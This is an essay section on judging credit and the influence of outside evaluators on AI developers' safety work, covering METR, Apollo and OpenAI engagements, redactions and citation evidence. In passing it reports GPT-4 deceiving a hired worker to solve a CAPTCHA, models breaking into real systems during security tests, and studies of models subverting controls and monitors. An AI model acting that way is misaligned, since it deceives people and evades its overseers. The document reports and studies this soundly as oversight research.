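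Patent applicants in the United States must cite any earlier work they know to be relevant to their application. Because this rule defines what applicants should disclose, it gives researchers a rare chance to study what they leave out. In *Strategic Citation*, Lampe (2012) used citation data to estimate that applicants withhold 21 to 33 percent of relevant citations, and found that they do so significantly less often for chemical and drug patents.

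Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2021) reject this conclusion in *Strategic Citation: A Reassessment*. They argue that Lampe's method is inconsistent with legal standards and normal procedure, including how courts identify deliberate withholding. They compiled more comprehensive data and found no evidence that applicants withhold citations. Lampe's range is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often companies deliberately hide their sources. An applicant may omit a relevant citation because a lawyer didn't think it mattered or because nobody remembered it, and outsiders can't easily distinguish these cases from concealment.

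It is much less controversial that companies leave out sources they have used, whatever the reason. Corsino and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Nelson of organizations that had developed products based on Stanford University's patents on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources. More than 82 percent of these organizations never cited the patents in their own inventions.

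Patent citations also depend on the law. US law punishes applicants much more for citing too little than for citing too much, so applicants cite generously. In Corsino and colleagues' sample, applicants added more citations when they had also sought a US patent, an increase equal to about 85 percent of the average number, although their inventors had not drawn on more outside knowledge.

AI developers have no comparable duty to disclose where a safety measure came from. There is also no equivalent of the patent examiners, who added about 60 percent of the citations in the same sample. Both differences suggest that developers will leave out at least as many sources as patent applicants do. But a patent applicant who cites earlier work may end up with a narrower patent, whereas Kestle would lose no legal right by citing Dunmore. The patent percentages therefore don't apply directly to developers,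 but a missing citation can still be normal even when the borrowing is certain.

The patent research also suggests that a citation does not always mean the cited work had an influence. In another survey that Corsino and colleagues describe, about a third of inventors had not known of the invention their own patent cited.

### Where a developer might give credit

Where a name appears can be a clue to what the person or group did. Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the front page*, compared the citations listed on the front page of US patents with those in the text, where applicants explain how the invention works and how it differs from earlier ones. Using a survey of patent attorneys, they estimate that a citation in the text is 19 to 44 percent more likely to have come from the inventor than a front-page citation that the patent office attributes to the applicant. About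 three-quarters of the citations in the text don't appear on the front page.

A safety policy has no list of names on its front page, but its acknowledgements section is somewhat like one. If Kestle thanks Dunmore in a list of forty names, this shows at most that Dunmore was involved. If Kestle cites Dunmore's paper beside the sentence that requires testing before internal use, whoever drafted or edited that sentence probably had the paper in mind. An evaluator who searches only the acknowledgements could miss such citations, which are better evidence.

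A good change log would be even more useful because it would give a date and a reason for each change. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments appeared to have weakened between versions without clear justification. They point out that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. The lack of logs and reasons also makes it difficult to credit anyone for an improvement. A log that reads "November: added testing before internal use" would still omit the reason for the change, which Dunmore's donors want to know.

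Co-authorship is good evidence that an outsider did some of the work, but a joint paper on testing methods doesn't show that the executives read it before they approved the rule. Counts of papers can also hide co-authorship. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper as a company's own if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author worked there. This rule is reasonable for their purpose, but it credits a joint paper entirely to the company when the first author is an employee, and it can miss a joint paper that an outsider led.

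A launch post is the document most people read, but it is usually the worst place to look for sources, because it has little room for them and is written for customers and the press. Comparing one developer's launch post with another's research paper would make the second developer look more generous with credit, because researchers routinely cite their sources. A fair comparison would use the same type of document from each developer, such as launch posts or policies.

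Developers could also say outright what they changed and why. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, suggest that companies which make public commitments should publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they did about each one, and especially on whether they acted differently than they would have without the commitments. All the motives above could bias a developer's answer, but it would at least address the right question.

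### What silence is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Kestle took its rule from Dunmore, then notices that Kestle never mentions Dunmore. If developers behaved like the organizations that used Stanford's patents, about 82 of 100 developers that had borrowed a rule would say nothing about it, as would all of 100 that had not borrowed. So 82 of the 182 silent developers, or 45 percent, would have borrowed, and Kestle's silence should lower the evaluator's estimate only from 50 percent to 45. The rate for safety policies could be quite different from the rate for biotechnology patents, but even if only half of borrowers stayed silent, the estimate would still be 33 percent.

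Silence is more informative when the developer usually gives credit. If Kestle cites a source for almost every clause of its policy, and developers that write such policies omit only one source in ten, the same calculation lowers the estimate from 50 percent to 9 percent. An evaluator should therefore check how consistently Kestle credits other people's ideas before concluding anything from its silence about Dunmore's.

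A developer may also say nothing about the measure itself. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their commitments to the White House, using only what the companies had published. Eleven got zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers acknowledge that a company might be keeping a commitment without publishing evidence of it, and that security concerns are one reason not to describe such protections. If an outside group had persuaded one of the 11 to improve its security, the company's public documents might not show the improvement or who prompted it.

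A similar problem affects claims about who was first. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developer, although academics and nonprofits were already exploring the subject. If one of the three companies later claimed to have invented this work, the count would be a reason to doubt the claim but not proof against it, because the company's researchers could have been working on the problem without publishing. The first version of the count also missed some relevant papers because of faulty code, which Delaney and colleagues corrected. Anyone who argues from an absence of papers needs to be sure that the search would have found them.

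An early internal document can be stronger evidence of where a measure came from than what a developer leaves out of its public statements. If Kestle produces a February draft that already requires testing before internal use, the idea can't have come from Dunmore's March paper. The file's history, not just its title page, has to support the February date. The idea could still have come from Dunmore if Kestle's engineers heard the proposal before the paper was published, for example at a talk in January. Kestle will naturally release drafts that help its case and withhold those that don't, but this doesn't change the date of a genuine February draft.

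The draft would confirm Kestle's account of where the idea came from, but perhaps not its account of why the rule passed. If the draft went unused until Dunmore's paper gave someone a reason to reopen it, Dunmore may still have led Kestle to adopt the rule sooner. If the February draft requires the tests but contains nothing about publishing a summary, Kestle can fairly claim credit for the tests, while Dunmore may have a good claim to credit for the summary.

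## How developers describe outside involvement in their safety work

Kestle may leave Dunmore out of the history of its testing rule and still name Dunmore near the top of its next launch document. Kestle looks careful when it names an outside tester, but less original when it says an idea came from outside. A developer can therefore keep the credit for designing its safeguards while using an outsider's reputation to make them more credible.

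### What a developer gains from naming testers

Few readers of a launch document could test a frontier model themselves. A bank choosing between Kestle and a rival can't judge whether Kestle's safeguards work, but its staff may have heard of Dunmore and will feel safer if Dunmore has looked at the model. A developer that cites outside involvement to reassure such readers is making a legitimacy claim.

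Developers have also begun to promise outside involvement for its own sake. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can keep that pledge by partnering with evaluators, regardless of what they find or how the company responds.

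Naming testers may also help the company after an accident, because it can say that outside experts examined the model and raised no alarm. METR, which declined the title of auditor, had the opposite interest, because the title would have exposed it to some of the blame.

A developer can truthfully say that an outside group tested its model even if the testing changed nothing. Suppose a developer called Kestle plans to launch a model on the 20th and gives Dunmore, an outside group, five days with it from the 12th. Dunmore finds that users can get the model to switch off a safety log. Kestle thanks Dunmore and launches on the 20th without fixing the problem. The launch document accurately lists Dunmore among the testers.

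A test can be valuable even if it doesn't change the launch, though. If Dunmore had looked hard and found nothing, Kestle would have been right to change nothing. The test would still have been valuable if a bad result would have delayed the launch. Outsiders can rarely observe directly whether it would have, so the best evidence is a commitment the company made before the test, or an earlier case in which it acted on a bad result.

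### The Alignment Research Center and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the tests used to assess them. OpenAI wrote that it had given early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources on its own, and the model failed in preliminary experiments. OpenAI also wrote in the card that GPT-4 told a hired worker it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

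OpenAI was fairly candid about the limits of this work. In the card, it described the limits on ARC's access that METR later quoted, and said that taking part in the outside testing did not mean endorsing OpenAI's release plans. Some readers still thought ARC was an auditor, so METR issued its correction in 2024. ARC had investigated an important question, but OpenAI had not said what it would do if ARC found a different answer.

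### Six questions to ask of an involvement claim

1. Who chose the question? Kestle could ask Dunmore to test the one safeguard that Kestle already knows to be strong. Dunmore's finding would be accurate, and a reader would learn little about the model from it.
2. What could the outsider see, and for how long? Five days with a nearly finished model is very different from three months with the training records. Skill matters too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was itself in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.
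3. Who paid, and in what form? Money is the obvious case, but free use of models and the prospect of another invitation can also create dependence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.
4. Who could redact or veto? A developer with a veto can suppress a conclusion. A developer that can only redact has to let the conclusion stand, but may be able to remove the evidence for it.
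5. Did the work come before the decision? Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, when the developer's own staff start using the model. Apollo evaluates models for a living and was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this argument, but the point about timing is sound.
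6. Did the decision change, or would a bad result have changed it? A useful answer names the decision.

Who chose the question, what access the outside group had, who paid for the work and who controlled publication all affect how much a reader should trust the findings. Whether the work influenced the developer is a separate question, which depends on when the work took place and what the developer decided. A launch document can leave out the information needed to judge either one and still contain no false statements.

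### METR's October review at Anthropic

On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section, from Anthropic's August report, covers the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend where mistakes are costly. Anthropic wrote the section, so it largely set the question for the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say that they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

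Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, after feedback from Anthropic, and say that none of their conclusions changed during the publication review.

This is reassuring about the text that METR sent to Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of what METR's staff might have written if Anthropic had no veto, because people who know that a company can block a document may soften it before they send it. Vetoes can also skew which reviews the public sees. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, six favorable and four critical, and vetoes two of the critical ones. If the reviewers can't mention the vetoes, the public sees eight reviews, 75 percent of them favorable instead of 60, and each one could truthfully state that the developer removed nothing from it.

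There is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't punish criticism. In May, METR published a review of an earlier Anthropic report, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Its objections included a staff survey's small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access. So the veto probably mattered less in October than it would have at a more defensive company, but a funder comparing evaluators should still treat a review subject to a veto as weaker evidence than the same review without one.

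Anthropic engaged the October reviewers before it announced new terms for METR, and they had much less access than the announcement described. The review is dated five days after the announcement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that the company would be unable to veto METR's conclusions. Someone who saw this news and the review in the same week could reasonably assume that METR had written the review under the new terms.

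The review also came about two months after the report it assessed. It could have influenced Anthropic's next report or later safeguards, but by itself it is evidence only of involvement. An earlier review by METR did change the report it assessed, which was Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage. Anthropic shared drafts, METR asked for more evidence, and the exchange led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR also said at the time that its methods would not have worked against a developer that was trying to game the review.

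### METR's November assessment at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a much larger project to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks, beginning on August 12. METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. As in its other work with developers, METR accepted free tokens but no payment. It used the tokens mostly to analyze data.

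Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes METR's access as broader than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

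This case shows the problems caused by a right to redact, which differ from those caused by a veto. METR could publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. But readers can check only part of the evidence for that conclusion. METR's main public analysis used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 those scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, so a skeptic could argue from the public evidence alone that improvement was only somewhat faster.

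In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence might therefore not settle the matter even if readers could see it.

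METR's access nevertheless revealed something Anthropic had not told the public. Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version was less firm. Its central estimate was just under two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

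METR published a second document on the same day. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which an evaluator that deferred to Anthropic would be unlikely to publish.

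METR's staff arrived four weeks after July 15, so they can't have influenced what Anthropic did with those models up to that date. So far, their work has most clearly affected what outsiders know. If Anthropic later tightens its safeguards because METR thought the threshold had been crossed, METR will have influenced a practice, and an evaluator would want a date and a document as evidence of that influence.

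### OpenAI's agreements with four organizations

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would carry out what it calls embedded assessments. The four groups are doing different kinds of work, though OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents them side by side.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If all six work full time, the pilot will take about two person-years of work, or four times as much as METR's assessment at Anthropic.

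Transluce, which builds tools for understanding the behavior of AI systems, has a narrower job. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Transluce said before it began what it planned to assess and expected to publish, so readers can compare the result with the plan.

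METR will study the largest training run OpenAI has done with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample intermediate versions of the model and read the monitoring records, but it can't choose a different run in this phase. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitors again.

Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to study what happens inside OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that the developer might one day buy has an obvious conflict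 of interest, although Goodfire's refusal is fairly good evidence that it wants to stay independent.

Of the four, Goodfire may well have the most influence on how OpenAI trains its models, because its findings go directly to the people who train them. That also makes it the least like an outside check, so counting all four as independent assessors confuses help with scrutiny. OpenAI can fairly take credit for accepting both, but only scrutiny gives the public a reason to believe OpenAI's safety claims.

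| Engagement | Question | Time and access | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Is one section of Anthropic's risk report sound? | Internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Eleven weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff, internal data and some fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact nonpublic information and removed most of the key evidence; METR could say so |
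| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Do models try to subvert their controls, and would anyone notice? | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What is happening inside models during training? | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |
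| METR at OpenAI | Did one large training run produce misbehavior that OpenAI missed? | Intermediate versions and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's protocols provide for responsible disclosure periods |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks on site | Transluce announced in advance what it expects to publish |

All four agreements concern models during training or internal use, or the tests that OpenAI applies to them, so the evaluators can report their findings while OpenAI can still act on them. But OpenAI hasn't made any particular decision depend on those findings. Apollo's four months will run into 2027, and until then OpenAI's announcement describes planned involvement.

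### Apollo's "meta-transparency" rights

OpenAI will let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo describes what it calls "meta-transparency" rights as an essential part of the pilot. They allow an evaluator that can't show its evidence to say that evidence is missing and how much that matters.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports and list the questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI removes confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can explain how that affects the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it.

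Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that someone turned off a monitor for a week in October, Apollo could check the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because one engineer's memory may be wrong. But it also gives OpenAI some control over a kind of evidence that is often the quickest way to find out what happened, so readers of the final reports should look at how many confirmations OpenAI refused.

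If Dunmore is free to mention redactions and mentions none, there probably weren't any that mattered. Without that freedom, a report that mentions no redactions could still be missing its most important page. METR has had similar rights in its recent work. In its study of four developers earlier in 2026, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November it stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. METR's willingness to say this makes its earlier statement more credible.

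Knowing how much evidence is missing doesn't replace that evidence. Six weeks before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. One reason she gave was that outsiders could then judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. She accepted that redactions would make this impossible to achieve in full. For example, METR's report on a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts. The November assessment fell much further short of her standard, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

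### AEF-1 and audit cards

Apollo had to negotiate its rights with OpenAI, and a smaller group with less to offer might not get them. A common standard would help. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluator's independence, its access and what it can disclose. If Dunmore refused to let Kestle use its name for any test below the standard, Kestle could no longer present five rushed days of testing as an independent evaluation by Dunmore. But Dunmore would lose its access by refusing, and Kestle might find a less strict tester. The standard therefore works best if many evaluators hold to it, or if customers and regulators ask for it specifically.

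Readers who want to compare two tests that both meet a minimum standard need more detail than whether each one passed. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation come with a structured summary of its context, covering who the auditors were, what they examined, how they did it, what they had access to, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. The researchers found that most of the existing evaluation reports they reviewed left out important parts of this context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest or the kind of access they had.

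Most of an audit card for METR's two engagements at Anthropic would be easy to fill in, because METR volunteers the information. Kestle would find it embarrassing to fill one in for its launch document, because it would have to write "five days, nearly finished model" under access and might have to admit under scope that the launch date was already fixed.

Both tools describe the evaluation, but judging influence also requires knowing what the developer did next. Developers could add a short list of the recommendations they received, noting which they followed and why they rejected the rest. OpenAI published something like this in 2025 for its gpt-oss models. Such a list would have shown that Kestle failed to fix the log.

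### Objections and replies

OpenAI's critics mainly object that it is delivering less than it promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by MPR News, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz dates this pledge to September 12 and notes that OpenAI's November announcement refers to the White House Accord instead and doesn't mention the pledge. He adds that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable, but he is glad that the pilot exists and thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. The critics' objection seems fair, because a developer's claims about outside involvement should be judged against its earlier promises, and OpenAI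 has so far offered more limited access than it promised.

A deeper objection is that an invited evaluator can't restrain the company that invited it. SE Gyges raised this doubt in the title of an essay, "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?" The rights that METR describes are rights to speak, so they aren't a check if a check means the power to stop something. Anthropic decides whether to let METR in, can turn down requests for information, and can remove the evidence from what METR writes. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold shows that a right to speak can still be worth having, though it would be worth less with a company that didn't care what regulators and its own staff think.

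Developers reply that some secrecy is justified. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It said the November redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

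This argument is stronger here than it would be for most business secrets. METR was studying what makes AI research go faster, and a public list of what works might bring about the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so it would have had reason to make them even if it didn't care about safety. Outside readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the unredacted text and judge whether the redactions were justified, without revealing the details to Anthropic's rivals.

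The other reply is that limited access still uncovers problems, sometimes by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

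Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident because they had to prepare files for METR. Anthropic had little to gain by admitting that its first scan had missed something, so its account is fairly credible. It might have noticed the gap later without METR, but the most natural reading is that METR's request prompted a far larger search and brought the discovery forward. An evaluator who looked only at what METR reported and which of its recommendations Anthropic followed would have missed one of the clearest effects METR had on the company that summer.

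## Gathering evidence that neither side prepared for an audience

Besides the letter to donors and the blog post, Dunmore and Kestle produced emails, drafts, calendars and old web pages, mostly when nobody was thinking about who would get credit for the testing rule. An evaluator should look for this material first and interview people last. An evaluator who starts by interviewing Dunmore's director will hear a good story and may then spend weeks looking for documents that fit it.

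### Dating the change and the proposal

The first step is to find out when Kestle's practice changed. Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of many public pages. If the copy of Kestle's safety policy from October 3 has no rule about internal use and the copy from November 14 has one, Kestle added the rule to the page between those dates. Comparing the full text of the two copies will also show any changes that Kestle never announced.

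The archive only dates the page, so Kestle's engineers may have been running the tests since February or may have put off starting until January. A launch document that gives the date of a test is better evidence of the practice.

The evaluator then needs the earliest date on which anyone at Kestle could have come across Dunmore's idea, which may be well before the March paper. Publication dates are easy to find. For example, METR's dated list of posts includes an argument from January 17, 2025, that testing models before public release is not an adequate way to manage their risks. That post can't have prompted a rule on internal testing that a developer already had in 2024, but an earlier conversation with METR's staff might have. METR was called ARC Evals until December 2023, so searching a developer's older documents for "METR" will miss the earlier mentions.

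Dates can disprove an attribution claim but can't prove one. If the paper came before the rule, that shows only that Dunmore's claim is possible. A short gap between the two is weaker evidence than people tend to think. If outside groups publish a proposal about internal testing roughly once a month, every new rule on the subject will come within a few weeks after one of them, whatever caused the rule.

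### Earlier work and rival causes

The next step is to find what Kestle had said or built before it could have heard of the proposal. Research papers, staff talks, job advertisements and public code are worth searching. If a Kestle engineer described trial runs of the tests at a conference the previous autumn, Dunmore can't claim credit for the idea.

Then the evaluator lists everything else that could have caused the rule. At Kestle that includes the August accident and the customer's contract, and elsewhere it might be a new law or a drop in the cost of testing. Competitors are easy to overlook. Cotra writes that AI companies find it socially and legally hard to share details privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. Kestle's engineers could have taken the rule from a rival's launch document. Neither Kestle nor Dunmore would want to give the rival credit,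 so neither would mention it.

Before searching, it helps to write down what evidence each possible cause would have left, because an evaluator who decides afterwards what counts as evidence can make almost any cause look convincing. If the accident led to the rule, the incident report probably recommends something like it. If the customer prompted the rule, the contract talks should predate the executives' vote.

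### Which sources are hardest to bend

Some sources are much easier than others for an interested person to shape. From hardest to easiest, the order is roughly this:

| Source | Why it is hard or easy to bend | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from before anyone knew the outcome | The writer couldn't fit the text to a result that hadn't happened yet | The owner releases the helpful ones and keeps the rest |
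| Differences between versions | Anyone with both copies can check them | They show what changed but seldom why |
| Meeting records | People keep them for routine reasons | Attendance is only involvement, and minutes often omit arguments |
| Testimony under oath | Lying is a crime, and an opponent may ask questions | Lawyers prepare the witness, who may answer only what someone asks |
| Recollection in interviews | The speaker knows the outcome, and often has a stake in it | Honest people misremember |
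| Publicity, including groups' progress reports | The speaker chose every word for an audience | It is mainly evidence of what the speaker wants people to believe |

The table ranks sources by how easily someone can distort them, not by how much they reveal. A calendar entry is hard to fake, but it shows almost nothing about why the executives voted as they did, which may come out only in an interview. The evaluator should therefore use the sources near the top to check claims from the sources near the bottom. Suppose Kestle's head of safety recalls that the rule was settled by May. If the same person forwarded Dunmore's paper in a June email and asked "should we do this?", the evaluator has good reason to doubt the recollection.

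Some evidence doesn't fit into one row. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. A false statement to Congress has legal consequences, but a witness still chooses what to include in written testimony. An evaluator would search such testimony for dates and contacts rather than for a verdict on who deserves credit.

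### The gpt-oss recommendations

Developers rarely publish which outside advice they took. OpenAI did so in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Before the release, it trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether a malicious user could push the model past the "High" danger threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, and gave them a draft paper, unpublished details and a one-hour question session.

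According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labeled high urgency. An appendix describes the changes and explains why OpenAI declined the other three urgent ones. For example, one reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop counting ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can fix errors in laboratory procedures, toward the danger threshold. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap. OpenAI didn't list the eight less urgent recommendations that it also declined.

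METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had made 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent, and the account describes what OpenAI did about each urgent one. For example, METR had asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added a set of biology procedures containing deliberate errors. A specific recommendation led to a specific change that both sides describe, which is far better evidence than an expression of thanks.

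The totals don't quite agree. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made 5, so at most 11 could have been urgent, but OpenAI counted 12. It may have merged overlapping recommendations. METR also wrote that OpenAI had indicated in the model card that it adopted 9 of METR's 17. But the card has no separate count for METR, and METR's own breakdown by category adds up to 8. These discrepancies aren't sinister, but an evaluator should work through the recommendations one by one instead of quoting an adoption rate.

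METR and OpenAI disagreed about whether OpenAI had met METR's request for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the "High" threshold. OpenAI listed its clarification of those criteria among the recommendations it had implemented. METR counted the request as only partly met because OpenAI still hadn't published the criteria. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but didn't share them. A reader who saw only OpenAI's list would have counted the request as fully met.

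The adoption rate also depends on what the reviewers could propose. OpenAI told them that a recommendation had to concern its testing, bear on catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The draft OpenAI gave the reviewers already set out the method and preliminary results for another model, so the review improved an existing method.

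OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and requested one material cut, a comparison of the published paper with the earlier draft. METR had included it to show how OpenAI responded to METR's request for clear criteria, but OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. METR disclosed the cut in a footnote and added that its conclusions hadn't changed. Readers still lost a kind of evidence that is among the hardest to distort.

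Even with both lists, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what it would have done without the review. One of the changes was to update an out-of-date virology test, which OpenAI's staff might have done anyway. An email listing planned changes, sent before the review, would help to answer this.

### Methods from research on lobbying

Political scientists have the same problem when they ask whether a lobby changed a law. Dür compares three methods for answering that question, each of which could also be used at an AI developer.

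Process tracing means following every step between a group's action and the result. The researcher establishes what the group wanted, how it tried to get it, whom it reached, how those people responded, and whether the result matched what the group wanted. One well-known study concluded that a club of large European companies, the European Round Table of Industrialists, helped bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. It relied on the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. For Kestle, the steps might be the March paper, an engineer forwarding it, a June memo citing it, and a vote by the executives.

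Process tracing tends to miss influence, because a step taken in private looks the same as one that never happened. Researchers also have no agreed standard for what counts as a lot of influence. Dür cites a case study of an oil companies' forum that vehemently opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills and helped to stop it. The study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because its influence was limited to technical questions.

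A quicker method is to ask people how influential a group was. This "attributed influence" method covers every channel, including those that leave no documents, but it measures perceptions of influence. Groups may exaggerate or play down their own influence, and their peers are no more reliable. In European trade policy, nonprofits say business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of nonprofits. Expert observers may repeat what they have read, so ten AI policy specialists who call METR influential may all be relying on the same few articles.

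The third method, preference attainment, compares the result with what the group wanted. One version takes the distance between the group's ideal and the decision-maker's starting position, then subtracts the distance between that ideal and the final decision. Suppose Dunmore wanted a four-week wait, Kestle's draft had one week, and the final rule had none. The distance grew from three weeks to four, so Dunmore scores minus one. But if a sales team was trying to get the whole rule dropped and Dunmore's objections saved the tests, that score badly understates what Dunmore achieved. More often this method overstates influence, since it's hard to rule out that a group got what it wanted for other reasons. Dür suggests combining it with process tracing, which tends to understate influence.

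The Dutch researchers Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren proposed a more systematic combination in 1999. The evaluator asks the group what it achieved, asks other key players whether they agree, and checks both views by process tracing. Suppose Dunmore claims credit for both the tests and the published summary. Kestle's staff credit it only with the summary, and the evaluator finds a February draft with the tests but no summary. All three views support Dunmore's claim to the summary, and two of them count against its claim to the tests. But Dür points out that combining methods doesn't solve the problem of which view to believe when they conflict.

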